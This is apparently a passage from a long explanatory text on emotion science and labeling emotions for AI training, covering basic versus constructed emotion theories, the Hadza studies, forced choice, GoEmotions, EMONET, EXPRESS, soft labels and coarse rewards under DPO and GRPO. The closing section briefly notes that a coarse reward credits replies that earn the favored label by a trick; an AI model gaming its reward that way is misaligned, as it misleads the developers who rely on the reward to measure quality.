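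The best evidence for recording context comes from a second set of ratings, in which some people rated the faces alone and others rated each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the combination correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). A developer who shows raters only a cropped face, or one message from a conversation, may be withholding most of what they would use to judge the emotion.

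### Replies from basic emotion researchers

Supporters of basic emotion theory have several explanations for weak links between faces and feelings. Display rules, the cultural norms about when to show or hide an emotion, may lead an angry person to smile. People also regulate their emotions and differ in their facial muscles, and errors in measuring the face or the feeling lower the correlation between them.

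Display rules are a plausible explanation, but they could explain away almost any mismatch unless they make a testable prediction. Researchers can test them by changing the audience. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Japanese and American students watched stressful videos. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans kept the same expressions.

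Another reply is that someone who feels both anger and sadness may not make the face predicted for either emotion. Cowen adds that people appraise the same event differently, so a scenario meant to provoke anger may leave some people sad or amused. In the actors study, the most intense scenarios tended to evoke more emotions than the others, and at high intensity the predicted faces were even less specific to their emotions. Both findings are consistent with Cowen's argument and with Barrett's claim that faces vary with the situation.

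In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues revise the theory. They accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. A study that codes only faces could therefore miss an emotion that the person expressed clearly by other means.

These replies defend the theory better than they defend labels based on faces. Anger may be a natural kind, but if an angry employee smiles because a manager is watching, a rater who sees only the smile will still record "happiness".

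### Evidence across cultures

If evolution produced a set of basic emotions, people everywhere should express them in similar ways. Ekman (1993) reports that no study had found a face that at least 70 percent of people in one culture labeled as one basic emotion and a similar percentage in another culture labeled as a different one. This rules out a complete swap, in which one culture's angry face is another's sad face, but it allows a good deal of other variation. Ekman's statement would still hold if 90 percent of people in one place saw anger in a face and people elsewhere were evenly split between anger, fear and disgust.

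In a broader study in *Nature*, quoted by MindBlog (2020), Cowen and colleagues found that 16 patterns of facial expression, including those English speakers often call awe, contentment and triumph, went with particular situations such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions. About 70 percent of the variation in these links was common to all 12 world regions they examined.

This is strong evidence that people's faces respond to situations in similar ways across the modern world. It doesn't show that each pattern expresses one inner state, because the analysis linked faces to situations, not to feelings. MindBlog points out that the study used emotion categories defined in English, and doesn't treat the result as contradicting Barrett's view.

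Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on how people in different cultures produce expressions, and concluded that production is largely universal, with some cultural variation. Athletes at the 2004 Olympics, for example, showed similar expressions of victory and defeat regardless of where they came from. But similarity across cultures doesn't guarantee that different emotions have different faces, since infants everywhere could make the same distressed face for both fear and anger. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers restrained the arms of 11-month-old infants in the United States, Japan and China to provoke anger, and showed them a growling toy gorilla to provoke fear. They found no clear relationship between either emotion and a specific facial configuration.

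### Labels and clusters in three datasets

Azari and colleagues tested whether emotion labels match the structure of data from the brain, the body and self-reports. They used both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. A supervised classifier learns from labeled examples to predict the labels of new ones. An unsupervised method receives no labels and looks for clusters, which are groups of examples that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. If the labels name the main divisions in the data, the clusters should roughly match the labels.

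The brain data came from 16 people who lay in a scanner and imagined themselves in spoken scenarios designed to produce happiness, sadness or fear. Each person completed 180 trials, 60 for each emotion. A neural network trained on part of a person's data and tested on the rest identified the intended emotion 46.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

For the unsupervised analysis, Azari and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a combination of bell-shaped clusters. They chose the number of clusters with a criterion that balances fit against complexity. One cluster fitted best for eight people, two for six people, and three for two people. When a person's data had more than one cluster, each contained a mix of happy, sad and fearful trials. The clusters didn't clearly correspond to valence or arousal either, so this result doesn't support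 the two-dimensional account over the categorical one.

The second dataset came from 46 people who wore heart monitors in daily life for 14 days. When a person's heart rate changed markedly without physical movement, a phone app prompted them to describe their feelings in their own words. Azari and colleagues took each person's three most frequent words and trained a classifier to predict them from six measures of heart activity. It was right 47.1 percent of the time. Because people used some words more than others, the researchers estimated chance by repeatedly shuffling the training labels. The classifier did better than at least 95 percent of those trained on shuffled labels. An earlier unsupervised analysis of the same recordings had found that the number of clusters varied from person to person. The same word could appear in several clusters and share a cluster with other words.

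The third dataset came from Cowen and Keltner's own study, in which 853 people watched the videos. Some marked which of 34 emotion words applied, and others rated their feelings on 14 scales, including valence, arousal and safety. Azari and colleagues labeled each video with its most frequently chosen emotion word and kept only the videos with the nine most common labels, which left 908. A classifier using the 14 scales chose the right label 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Clustering the same ratings without the labels produced three groups. One group mixed adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire, all broadly pleasant.

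Azari and colleagues also looked for clusters in the answers to the 34 words. With one method, they found no clear way to reduce the 34 to a smaller number, while the results of another suggested five components. Cowen and Keltner had found more than 20 in the same data. The number of emotions found therefore depends partly on the statistical method.

One of the paper's criticisms of Cowen and Keltner is mistaken. Cowen and Keltner reported that 75 percent of the videos produced significant agreement among raters on at least one emotion, and Azari and colleagues reply that only 41.6 percent did so on a single emotion. But 41.6 percent is 908 out of 2,185, the share of videos whose top emotion was common enough across the videos to pass the filter. A video that everyone labeled "boredom" would have failed the filter if boredom was the top emotion for few other videos.

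### How a classifier can succeed without natural categories

It may seem odd that a classifier can predict labels that don't match the clusters in the data. A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose people's bodily activation follows a single bell curve with no gaps, and a researcher labels the upper half "fear" and the lower half "calm". Suppose also that heart rate follows a bell curve and has a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ with activation. A classifier that answers "fear" whenever heart rate is above average will be right with probability

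$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The classifier does much better than chance, although the researcher drew the boundary at an arbitrary point. A clustering method would correctly find one group.

Now suppose that fear and calm really are separate states, that heart rate follows a bell curve within each, and that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. A classifier that draws the line halfway between the averages is right 69 percent of the time. The combined data still form a single hump, because two equally common groups of this kind produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With a few hundred measurements, a clustering method would usually report one group here as well.

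In both cases, the classifier is correct about two thirds of the time and the clustering method finds one group, although the categories are natural in only one case. In practice, we therefore can't use these results to tell whether the categories are natural.

Clusters can also be real but irrelevant. If a pile of letters contained complaints and thank-you notes in both English and French, a clustering method would probably separate them by language, because that is the biggest difference. A classifier with the right labels could still learn to recognize complaints. Azari and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened in their data. If emotion affects the measurements only slightly, clusters may form around stronger influences, such as the time of day or what the person ate for breakfast.

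### Two explanations for the mismatch

Azari and colleagues consider two explanations and say they can't choose between them based on their results. The first is that emotion categories are real and stable, but the measurements were too noisy, sparse or simplified to reveal them. The second is that each emotion word covers a varied population of episodes, and the classifier succeeds by using features that happen to separate the examples in the study.

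They tried to rule out one version of the first explanation by creating artificial brain data in which each emotion activated its own set of regions. The clustering method recovered these categories better than chance, even when the data contained extreme random noise. This test is less informative about real brains, where the setting of a story or the memories it brings up could produce stronger patterns than emotion does.

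The design of the brain study illustrates the second explanation. Each person heard 30 scenarios for each emotion, each of them twice. The classifier was trained on five of the six scanning runs and tested on the sixth. If the two presentations of a scenario fell in different runs, the classifier could have done better than chance by recognizing the story. It might then have learned to distinguish three arbitrary sets of stories almost as well as happiness, sadness and fear.

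A stronger test would use both new people and new scenarios. Azari and colleagues note that most studies vary only one of these, and that many use only a few stereotypical examples. They recommend sampling more varied episodes, recording each person's goals, bodily state and surroundings, and running both kinds of analysis on the same data. For a developer, a classifier's accuracy on held-out data shows that it has learned the label scheme, but not that the scheme matches natural divisions between emotions.

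Barrett's theory of how the brain constructs emotions needs its own evidence, since a failure to find natural categories of emotion doesn't show how the brain constructs them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticizes her emphasis on how the brain senses and regulates the body, and defends a rival theory in which rewards and punishments produce emotional states that then guide a person's actions.

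### Dimensions, categories and gradients

A larger study of self-reports supports the idea of gradients but finds far fewer dimensions than Cowen and Keltner did. In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, Han and Adolphs (2024) had more than 1,000 people rate about 150 short stories, about 1,000 of Cowen and Keltner's videos, and more than 10,000 everyday experiences during the COVID pandemic. Valence and arousal emerged from all three sources. The experiences formed continuous gradients, with no clear clusters even for the basic emotions.

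Three dimensions explained 82 percent of the variation shared by the rating scales for the stories, and 81 percent for the videos. But Cowen estimates that valence and arousal capture at most 30 percent of the variation in the emotions people reliably report. These are percentages of different totals. Han and Adolphs's scales included several that rise and fall with pleasantness, such as happiness, safety and fairness, and each added scale like these increases the share that a single dimension can explain. Cowen and Keltner's list contained many specific words, such as nostalgia and sexual desire, that a pleasantness score doesn't distinguish. A developer may need only the first few dimensions to tell whether a conversation is going badly, but needs more to tell grief from guilt.

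The results for everyday life are less clear. Even four dimensions explained only 54 percent of the common variation, and the standard tests for choosing the number of dimensions gave anywhere from one to eight. The stories and videos came from collections built around a list of emotion categories, so results based on them may make emotions look more orderly than they usually are.

Both studies are evidence against sharp boundaries in what people report feeling. They don't directly refute Ekman, who left subjective experience off his list of defining characteristics because too little was known about how it relates to the rest of an emotion. Two states could blend into each other in people's reports and still have separate evolutionary origins.

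Recent brain studies give some support to both dimensions and categories. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, showed 18 people faces and pairs of phrases that changed from one emotion to another. Each change is a movement in some direction across a map of valence and arousal. When people navigate physical space, activity in certain brain areas repeats with every 60 degrees of direction, a sign that the brain is using a hexagonal grid. Ma and Kragel found this pattern for emotions in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Brain responses to movements aligned with the grid had an average correlation of 0.080, compared with 0.073 for misaligned movements.

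The difference is small but held up under several checks. It suggests that the brain can organize knowledge about emotions by valence and arousal. However, participants had to judge changes in one or the other on every trial, so the task may have encouraged them to think in those terms. The study also tested knowledge of emotions shown in faces and phrases, which may be structured differently from the emotions people feel.

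In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected judgments without emotion labels. They showed an AI model 2,180 of Cowen and Keltner's videos, three at a time, and asked which was the odd one out. They then used the 7.1 million answers to describe each video with 30 numbers. These descriptions followed emotion categories more closely than broad dimensions, but 13 of the 30 numbers combined the two. The descriptions also matched the brain activity of five people watching the videos better than descriptions based on human ratings did.

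Du and colleagues suggest that rating scales distort emotions by forcing them into fixed labels, and that comparisons preserve more of the structure. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using comparisons instead of ratings. The researchers simulated the human odd-one-out choices from people's existing ratings, so the human data still depended on the fixed labels. The AI model also saw the videos directly and could have used visual details that affect the brain without affecting emotion. Asking people to make some of the same comparisons, and matching the videos for visual content, would show how much of the advantage comes from dropping the labels.

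## How the list of emotion words shapes the answers

Most people who label emotions for a dataset choose from a given list of words. Psychologists call this forced choice, and they call it free labeling when people answer in their own words. A list can make raters' answers agree without changing what any of them thinks.

Suppose four raters read the message "They gave my shift away without asking me. Great." In their own words, they might say the writer feels betrayed, fed up, disrespected and bitter, so no two answers match. If the only options are joy, fear, anger and sadness, all four would probably choose anger, and agreement would rise from zero to 100 percent. The raters may have agreed all along, since all four words can describe kinds of anger. But a rater who thought the writer felt hurt might also have chosen anger as the closest option, and the dataset would contain the same four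 labels either way.

### Guessing by elimination

A list of emotion words also gives people ideas and clues about how to label a face. *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task* (Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments on both effects. In one, people labeled scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" when the faces came with a story about that feeling. In another, children learned to label an artificial "blowfish" face with the made-up word "pax" during a forced-choice task.

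Elimination helps most when the list is short. If a person can rule out $m$ of $n$ answers and guesses among the rest, the chance of being right is $1/(n-m)$. For an unpleasant-looking face and a list of six words, ruling out happiness and surprise raises that chance from 17 to 25 percent. With two options, ruling out the wrong one leaves the correct answer. Someone who hears a story about anger, followed by a shout and a laugh, can choose the shout just by noticing that the laugh is pleasant.

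Researchers can correct forced-choice scores for guessing with the formula

$$c = \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers. With two options, a score of 75 percent becomes 50 percent. The formula removes the expected benefit of blind guessing but not the benefit of elimination. A person who can tell only pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones gets every choice between a shout and a laugh right, and the corrected score is still 100 percent.

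### The Hadza studies

Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, used both formats with the Hadza, a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania who hunt and gather much of their food. The Hadza are a modern population, but they live in small groups on a savanna like the one where early humans are thought to have lived. If evolution gave everyone the ability to read certain emotions from faces, Hadza adults should have it too.

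In the first study, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults looked at six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected word or a synonym in 73 percent of their answers, and the Hadza in 24 percent.

| Face | Expected emotion | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | Happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15% | 76% |
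| Pout | Sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0% | 69% |

The two groups seem to agree about the scowl, but the Hadza also applied their word for anger to 26 percent of the pouts, 21 percent of the gasps and 17 percent of the wrinkled noses. A dictionary of their language contained only 21 words that clearly refer to mental states, so their word for anger may cover more than the English word does.

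Part of the gap depends on what counts as a match. The Hadza often described what a person was doing. 42 percent said the pouting person was crying, which didn't count as sadness. If it had, as many as 54 percent of their answers for the pout would have matched, instead of 12 percent. But people also cry from pain or anger, and some Hadza said the person with the wrinkled nose was crying too. The choice of photographs also favored the Americans, because Gendron and colleagues used only faces that at least 75 percent of an American sample had matched to the intended emotion.

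The second study used forced choice. Participants heard a short story that included an emotion word and then chose between two faces. Gendron and colleagues varied whether the faces differed in pleasantness, in arousal, in both or in neither. They estimated these chances of choosing the expected face:

| Difference between the two faces | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness and arousal | 80% | 90% |
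| Pleasantness only | 77% | 87% |
| Arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| Neither | 64% | 87% |

The Hadza did much better when one face looked pleasant and the other didn't. The strictest trials, in the last row, paired faces such as a scowl and a gasp. In these, 58 percent of the Hadza and 94 percent of the Americans chose the expected face more often than chance.

Even here, the Hadza as a group did better than guessing, mainly because of fear. They chose the gasp for a story about fear 72 percent of the time, while they chose the expected expression 61 percent of the time for anger and 59 percent for disgust. Gendron and colleagues discount the result for fear because it didn't appear in free labeling or in other small-scale societies. But people can often recognize things they can't name, such as a tune whose title they have forgotten, so free labeling may underestimate what the Hadza saw in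 the gasp.

In the strictest trials, the Hadza scored 28 percent and the Americans 74 percent after correction for guessing. In free labeling, they averaged 25 and 68 percent for the same three expressions. The two formats therefore give similar averages once participants can't use pleasantness and arousal to pick the answer. But the Hadza's results for individual expressions differed greatly between formats. Nearly all of their matches in free labeling came from the scowl, while in forced choice they did best with the gasp. A researcher could therefore conclude from free labeling that the Hadza recognize anger, or from forced choice that they recognize fear.

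### Made-up sounds for unfamiliar emotions

Hoemann and colleagues tested whether forced choice could make an emotion look universal when there was no reason to think it was. They chose six emotion concepts that have no single word in English and were unfamiliar to the Hadza. These included *gigil*, a Philippine word for the urge to squeeze something very cute, and *liget*, a word from the Ilongot people of the Philippines for the energy and focus of pursuing a challenge. The researchers made up a vocal sound for each concept, so nobody could have learned beforehand which sound was supposed to express which emotion.

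The procedure copied an earlier study that had reported universal recognition of emotional sounds. Each of 55 Hadza participants heard a story that ended with the unfamiliar word, and explained how the person in the story felt. The participant then heard two of the sounds and chose the one that fitted the story. Participants completed five trials with each story before moving on to the next emotion.

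The Hadza chose the intended sound significantly more often than chance for three of the six emotions, and their results for two others just missed significance. Chinese and American participants also beat chance overall. But when 19 of the Hadza described the sounds freely, without the stories, their answers showed little consistency. Researchers usually treat above-chance scores on this task as evidence that an emotion is universal, and by that standard *liget* would be universal.

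The effect was modest. For *liget*, the Hadza chose the intended sound 58 percent of the time, or 16 percent after correcting for guessing. The experiment tested the whole procedure at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the stories, the repeated trials or having participants explain the feeling.

Bryant (2022) argues in *Vocal communication across cultures* that participants succeeded largely because the sounds suited their meanings. The sound for *gigil* was a high-pitched, happy squeal, which fits a story about an adorable baby. The wrong answer on each trial was drawn at random from the other five emotions, so it often differed in pleasantness too. This is a good objection to the idea that the format alone creates the agreement. But it also weakens the usual argument for universal emotions. If people can match an unfamiliar emotion to a sound by general resemblance,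 they could match a fear story to a scream in the same way, without an inborn category for fear.

Bryant points out that if people learn the categories during the task, their scores should rise from trial to trial. He knows of no study that has checked this.

### The case for lists

Bryant defends structured choices mainly by arguing that free answers are very hard to interpret. People may understand the question differently, and translation can change what they said. He reports that 69 percent of the free answers in an earlier study of the Himba in Namibia weren't appropriate to the question. If participants don't understand a task, their answers can't show whether they recognize an emotion.

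A forced choice can also have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the researcher's theory. Bryant describes an experiment in which speakers looked at a photograph of a face and tried to express its emotion with their voices. Listeners from the Shuar, an Amazonian people, heard a recording and chose which of two faces the speaker was imitating. They did better than chance for anger, sadness, happiness and fear. This is a stronger test than asking whether a sound matches the emotion a researcher intended, although listeners could still have relied on pleasantness or arousal.

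Forced choice doesn't guarantee agreement either. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments on emotion perception in small-scale societies since 2008. Three of the four that supported universal recognition used forced choice, but so did some of those that found substantial variation.

Coders in the Hadza study agreed very well on which free answers matched the expected emotions. But they used groups of synonyms based on American usage, so their agreement doesn't settle whether "crying" should count as sadness. Free labeling lets researchers choose the categories after collecting the answers. Other researchers can later sort the same answers differently, which is a great advantage over using a list, because nobody can recover an answer that the list didn't allow.

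Developers have a strong practical reason to use a list, because a training algorithm can't readily combine "fed up" and "bitter" unless someone first decides how the two words are related. A sensible compromise is to write the list from free answers in a small pilot, as CH-Wang and colleagues did for their checkboxes, and leave a space for answers that don't fit.

### How GoEmotions chose 27 emotions

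*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) followed part of this approach. Its dataset contains 58,009 Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral", and was the largest hand-labeled emotion dataset at the time. The first version of the list included Ekman's six emotions and emotions that Keltner and Alan Cowen, a co-author of the paper, had found in people's responses to videos.

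Raters tried the list on 3,000 comments and then, after a revision, on another 2,000. They could type in any missing emotion. The team added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse, which raters had often suggested or which seemed common in the comments. It removed boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness, because raters disagreed about them or rarely chose them.

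Removing the labels that raters disagree about increases agreement, but it doesn't make raters better at reading emotions. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the agreement in the final data. The developer of a teaching chatbot may care a great deal whether a user is bored, but this list has no label for boredom, so a rater would probably have to mark a bored user's message as neutral.

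Three raters labeled each comment, and if no two of them chose the same emotion, two more raters labeled it. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They could select several emotions per comment, and they saw only the comment, without its author or the forum it came from. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 percent of the comments, and at least three did for 31 percent. The 94 percent figure overstates how readily raters agreed, because comments with no match among the first three raters got two more.

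Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction is essential for rare emotions. If two raters each mark grief on 1 percent of comments at random, they will agree 98 percent of the time, almost always because neither marked it. For a rare label, kappa is close to the chance that a second rater chooses it when the first one has.

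| Emotion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 |
| Love | 0.56 |
| Amusement | 0.47 |
| Anger | 0.31 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 |
| Grief | 0.10 |

When one rater chose gratitude, a second would agree about three quarters of the time, but for grief only about one time in ten. The emotions with the highest agreement tend to be signaled by obvious words. "Thanks" is the strongest sign of gratitude, closely followed by "thank", and "lol" is the strongest sign of amusement. In such cases the label mostly repeats what a simple word search would find. The labels are least reliable in the harder cases, where human judgment would be most useful.

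For training, Demszky and colleagues removed every label that only one rater had chosen, which left 93 percent of the comments with at least one label. The filter removes careless answers, but also the answer of a single rater who noticed sarcasm that the others missed. Because the team drew its test comments from the filtered data, the test scores don't measure how well a model handles the comments that people found most ambiguous. The public release includes all the original ratings, so a developer can undo the filter.

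### From 27 labels to six

Many older datasets use only Ekman's six emotions, so Demszky and colleagues also provide a rule for merging their labels:

| Merged label | Original labels |
|---|---|
| Anger | Anger, annoyance, disapproval |
| Disgust | Disgust |
| Fear | Fear, nervousness |
| Joy | Admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
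| Sadness | Sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse |
| Surprise | Surprise, confusion, curiosity, realization |

Two of the paper's sample comments show what this merger discards. One, "Guilty of doing this tbph", is labeled remorse. In the other, labeled disappointment, the writer tried to send something to a friend but somebody "knocked it away". Reducing the 27 labels to six turns both into sadness, although the first writer is admitting a fault and the second is describing a setback that somebody else caused. A chatbot that consoled both would misread the first, who may want to apologize or may only be joking.

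Some of the merged labels are wrong for individual comments. For example, one commenter isn't sure what something is and asks why people hate it. The merging rule changes the original label, confusion, to surprise, although nothing in the comment suggests that the writer was surprised.

Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the labels. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. The average F1 was 0.46 for the full list, 0.64 for the Ekman groups and 0.69 for an even coarser division into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. The coarser tasks are easier partly because confusing two emotions in the same group, such as remorse and disappointment, no longer counts as a mistake. The higher scores therefore don't show that the shorter lists are more useful.

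### Forty emotions

In *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) use a longer list, based partly on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. They had GPT-4 extract emotion words from the *Handbook of Emotions*, a standard reference work, then worked with psychologists to group the resulting 170 terms into 40 categories. The list includes bodily and mental states such as fatigue, intoxication and concentration. The researchers don't claim that the categories are biologically universal.

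For the main test set, psychology experts scored 2,500 AI-generated faces from 0 to 7 on all 40 emotions, with four experts rating each face. An expert who saw both bitterness and disappointment could therefore record how strong each one seemed.

The experts agreed poorly. Their average weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.20. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for more than two raters, averaged 0.19 but ranged from 0.58 for elation to −0.08 for interest. Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from ambiguous faces rather than rater mistakes. The high figure for elation makes general carelessness unlikely. But the experts may have understood a word like "interest" differently, or used different parts of the 0-to-7 scale, and the agreement figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

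The team's own model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but they agreed so little that this is a low standard. The model learned partly from another set of images, where the team handled disagreement in the opposite way, by excluding every image on which a rater dissented. One rater judged whether a face showed a particular emotion, a second checked the faces that the first had accepted, and a third checked those that remained.

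*EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset, applies the same 40 categories to speech. Six experts rated 12,600 AI-generated clips. For each judgment, an expert heard a clip, was given one target emotion, and marked that emotion as absent, mild or intense. An expert who was asked about bitterness but heard sadness could record only that bitterness was absent. Agreement was again low, with a reliability coefficient of 0.14.

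### Labels that keep several answers

A dataset can label a message with more than one emotion in two ways. A multi-label scheme treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, so a message can be labeled both angry and sad. A distributional label divides 100 percent among the emotions, usually in proportion to how many raters chose each one.

Suppose ten raters each choose one word for the message about the lost shift, and six choose anger and four choose sadness. If $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose emotion $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability a model gives it, the usual loss is

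$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

Like the soft-label loss for pairs of replies, it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' shares. A majority label replaces the shares with 100 percent anger, which changes what the model learns:

| Model's prediction | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 60% anger, 40% sadness | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% anger, 10% sadness | 0.11 | 0.98 |

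Training on the majority label favors an overconfident prediction, while training on the share of raters who chose each label favors a prediction that matches the raters. A distributional reward model can similarly learn that people disagree about a reply.

Schuhmann and colleagues recommend predicting distributions for faces instead of looking for a single authoritative label. LaPalme, Barsade and colleagues (2023), in *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, apply a similar idea to testing how well people recognize emotions. They treat emotions as fuzzy sets, categories without sharp boundaries, and give each possible answer a degree of correctness. Someone who sees anger in a display of disgust is closer than someone who sees amusement, but an ordinary test would mark both answers wrong.

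Even a distribution doesn't show whether raters disagreed or all saw the same mixture of emotions. A split of 60 percent anger and 40 percent sadness could come from either. Averaging the scores for faces creates the same problem, since an average of 4 for bitterness could come from four scores of 4, or from two scores of 7 and two of 1. In GoEmotions, a comment can keep both anger and sadness after filtering because two raters each chose both, or because two of five raters chose anger and two others chose sadness. In the first case the chatbot should probably respond to both feelings, and in the second it might do better to ask what the writer meant. Developers can preserve this difference by keeping each rater's answers separate.

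### Felt and perceived emotion

All of these labels record what an observer perceived. The person who wrote a Reddit comment may have felt something else, and the AI-generated faces and voices don't belong to anyone who felt anything. Observers can describe their impressions more precisely with a longer list, but they still can't learn from it what a person felt. LaPalme and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognized a deliberately hidden emotion less than 20 percent of the time, even in close friends.

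In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues built a dataset called EXPRESS by searching Reddit for posts in which people described their own feelings with phrases such as "I feel afraid". They then hid the emotion word and asked language models to fill it in. The roughly 33,700 posts contain 251 different emotion words.

The best model Shu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, supplied the writer's exact word 31 percent of the time. Some misses were near-synonyms, so they also compared words by their links to eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. By this measure, GPT-4o matched the writer 39 percent of the time. Giving it four examples from similar posts raised the two figures to 36 and 44 percent. Newer models might well do better, but part of the difficulty doesn't come from the model, since people with the same feeling may call it "thankful" or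 "grateful".

Three emotion experts then judged 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different emotional profiles. They chose the word that fitted each post better, without knowing which was the model's. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. In the rest, they either considered both words suitable or gave three different answers. All three experts agreed on only 36 percent of the posts.

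If these experts had labeled the posts for a dataset, they would often have replaced the writer's word with one that seemed more plausible to them. They tended to choose the model's words for being more specific or closer to the definition of an emotion, and the writers' words for fitting the context. The writer's word is also an imperfect record of the feeling, since someone may write "sad" because it is a common word or because "ashamed" would be harder to admit.

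EXPRESS also depends on a list. Shu and colleagues searched for 271 emotion words, so the dataset leaves out feelings that people describe with other words or show without naming. The message about the lost shift would be missing because it contains no emotion word.

The posts provide much more context than most emotion datasets, averaging 259 words compared with 13 for the comments in GoEmotions. But adding more of a post eventually stops helping. GPT-4o did equally well with excerpts of about 350 words and with full posts of about 1,350. Some of the context that matters isn't in the text. "Great" in the shift message might express despair if the writer had needed the money for rent, or be sincere if they had wanted the day off.

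Emotion words record intensity unevenly, so intensity needs its own entry on the rating form. GoEmotions has separate labels for anger and annoyance, which it defines as mild anger, but no comparable pair for disgust or gratitude. In EXPRESS, the writer's choice between "angry" and "furious" preserves some of the intensity, but comparing the words by their basic emotions discards it, because both have the same profile. A score from 0 to 7 for each emotion records intensity directly, although two raters may still use a 5 for different intensities.

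Whether a developer should collect felt or perceived emotions depends on what the model is for. For a chatbot that comforts upset users, the developer needs to know what the user feels, and the best label is the user's own description or their answer to a follow-up question. A reward model that penalizes cold replies has to predict how readers will react to a reply, so observers' impressions are the right data. The instructions to raters should specify which kind of emotion to label. Otherwise, a rater could label the chatbot's advice to wait until morning about a tight chest as "caring" for the emotion it seems to express, or "fear" for the emotion it provokes.

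## Training a model against a coarse reward

An emotion label, a grade or a user's thumbs-up can serve as the reward in training. The policy writes thousands of new replies and learns to repeat whatever scored well. A coarse reward gives the same score to every reply with the same label, so it doesn't train the policy to prefer one of them over another. It also rewards replies that get the favored label by a trick.

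### No guidance within a category

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot with 1 for any answer to the chest-pain question that includes the urgent warning, and with 0 for any other answer:

| Reply | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, kind tone | 1 | 10% | 25% |
| Warning, curt tone | 1 | 30% | 74% |
| No warning | 0 | 60% | 1% |

The last column follows from a formula that Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

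$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, a reward of 1 multiplies a reply's probability by about 148 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Both replies with the warning get the same boost, so the policy learns to give the warning, but the curt reply stays three times as likely as the kind one.

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several replies to one prompt and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies on faulty automatic rewards, give the formula for a reply's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the reply's probability:

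$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Ignoring it, groups of four replies get these advantages:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4.81, 4.79, 4.80, 4.80 | 1.41, −1.41, 0, 0 |
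| 5, 1, 3, 3 | 1.41, −1.41, 0, 0 |

The first group gives no learning signal, even if one of the four replies was far better than the rest. In the second, a difference of a hundredth of a point affects training as much as a difference of two whole grades does in the third. Replacing whole grades with decimals therefore helps only if the decimals reflect real differences in quality. Otherwise, training amplifies the reward model's noise.

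Dividing by the group's standard deviation also discards strength of preference across prompts. Suppose one reply in four adds a medical warning worth \$100, and on another prompt one reply in four fixes a spelling error worth 20 cents. The better reply gets an advantage of 1.73 in both cases. A developer could pay raters to price every improvement, as Whitfill and Slocum did, and this step would still remove the difference in price between the two prompts. A variant called Dr. GRPO keeps that difference by dropping the division. Another, DAPO, leaves out groups in which all the rewards are equal, but the policy still doesn't learn which of those replies was best.

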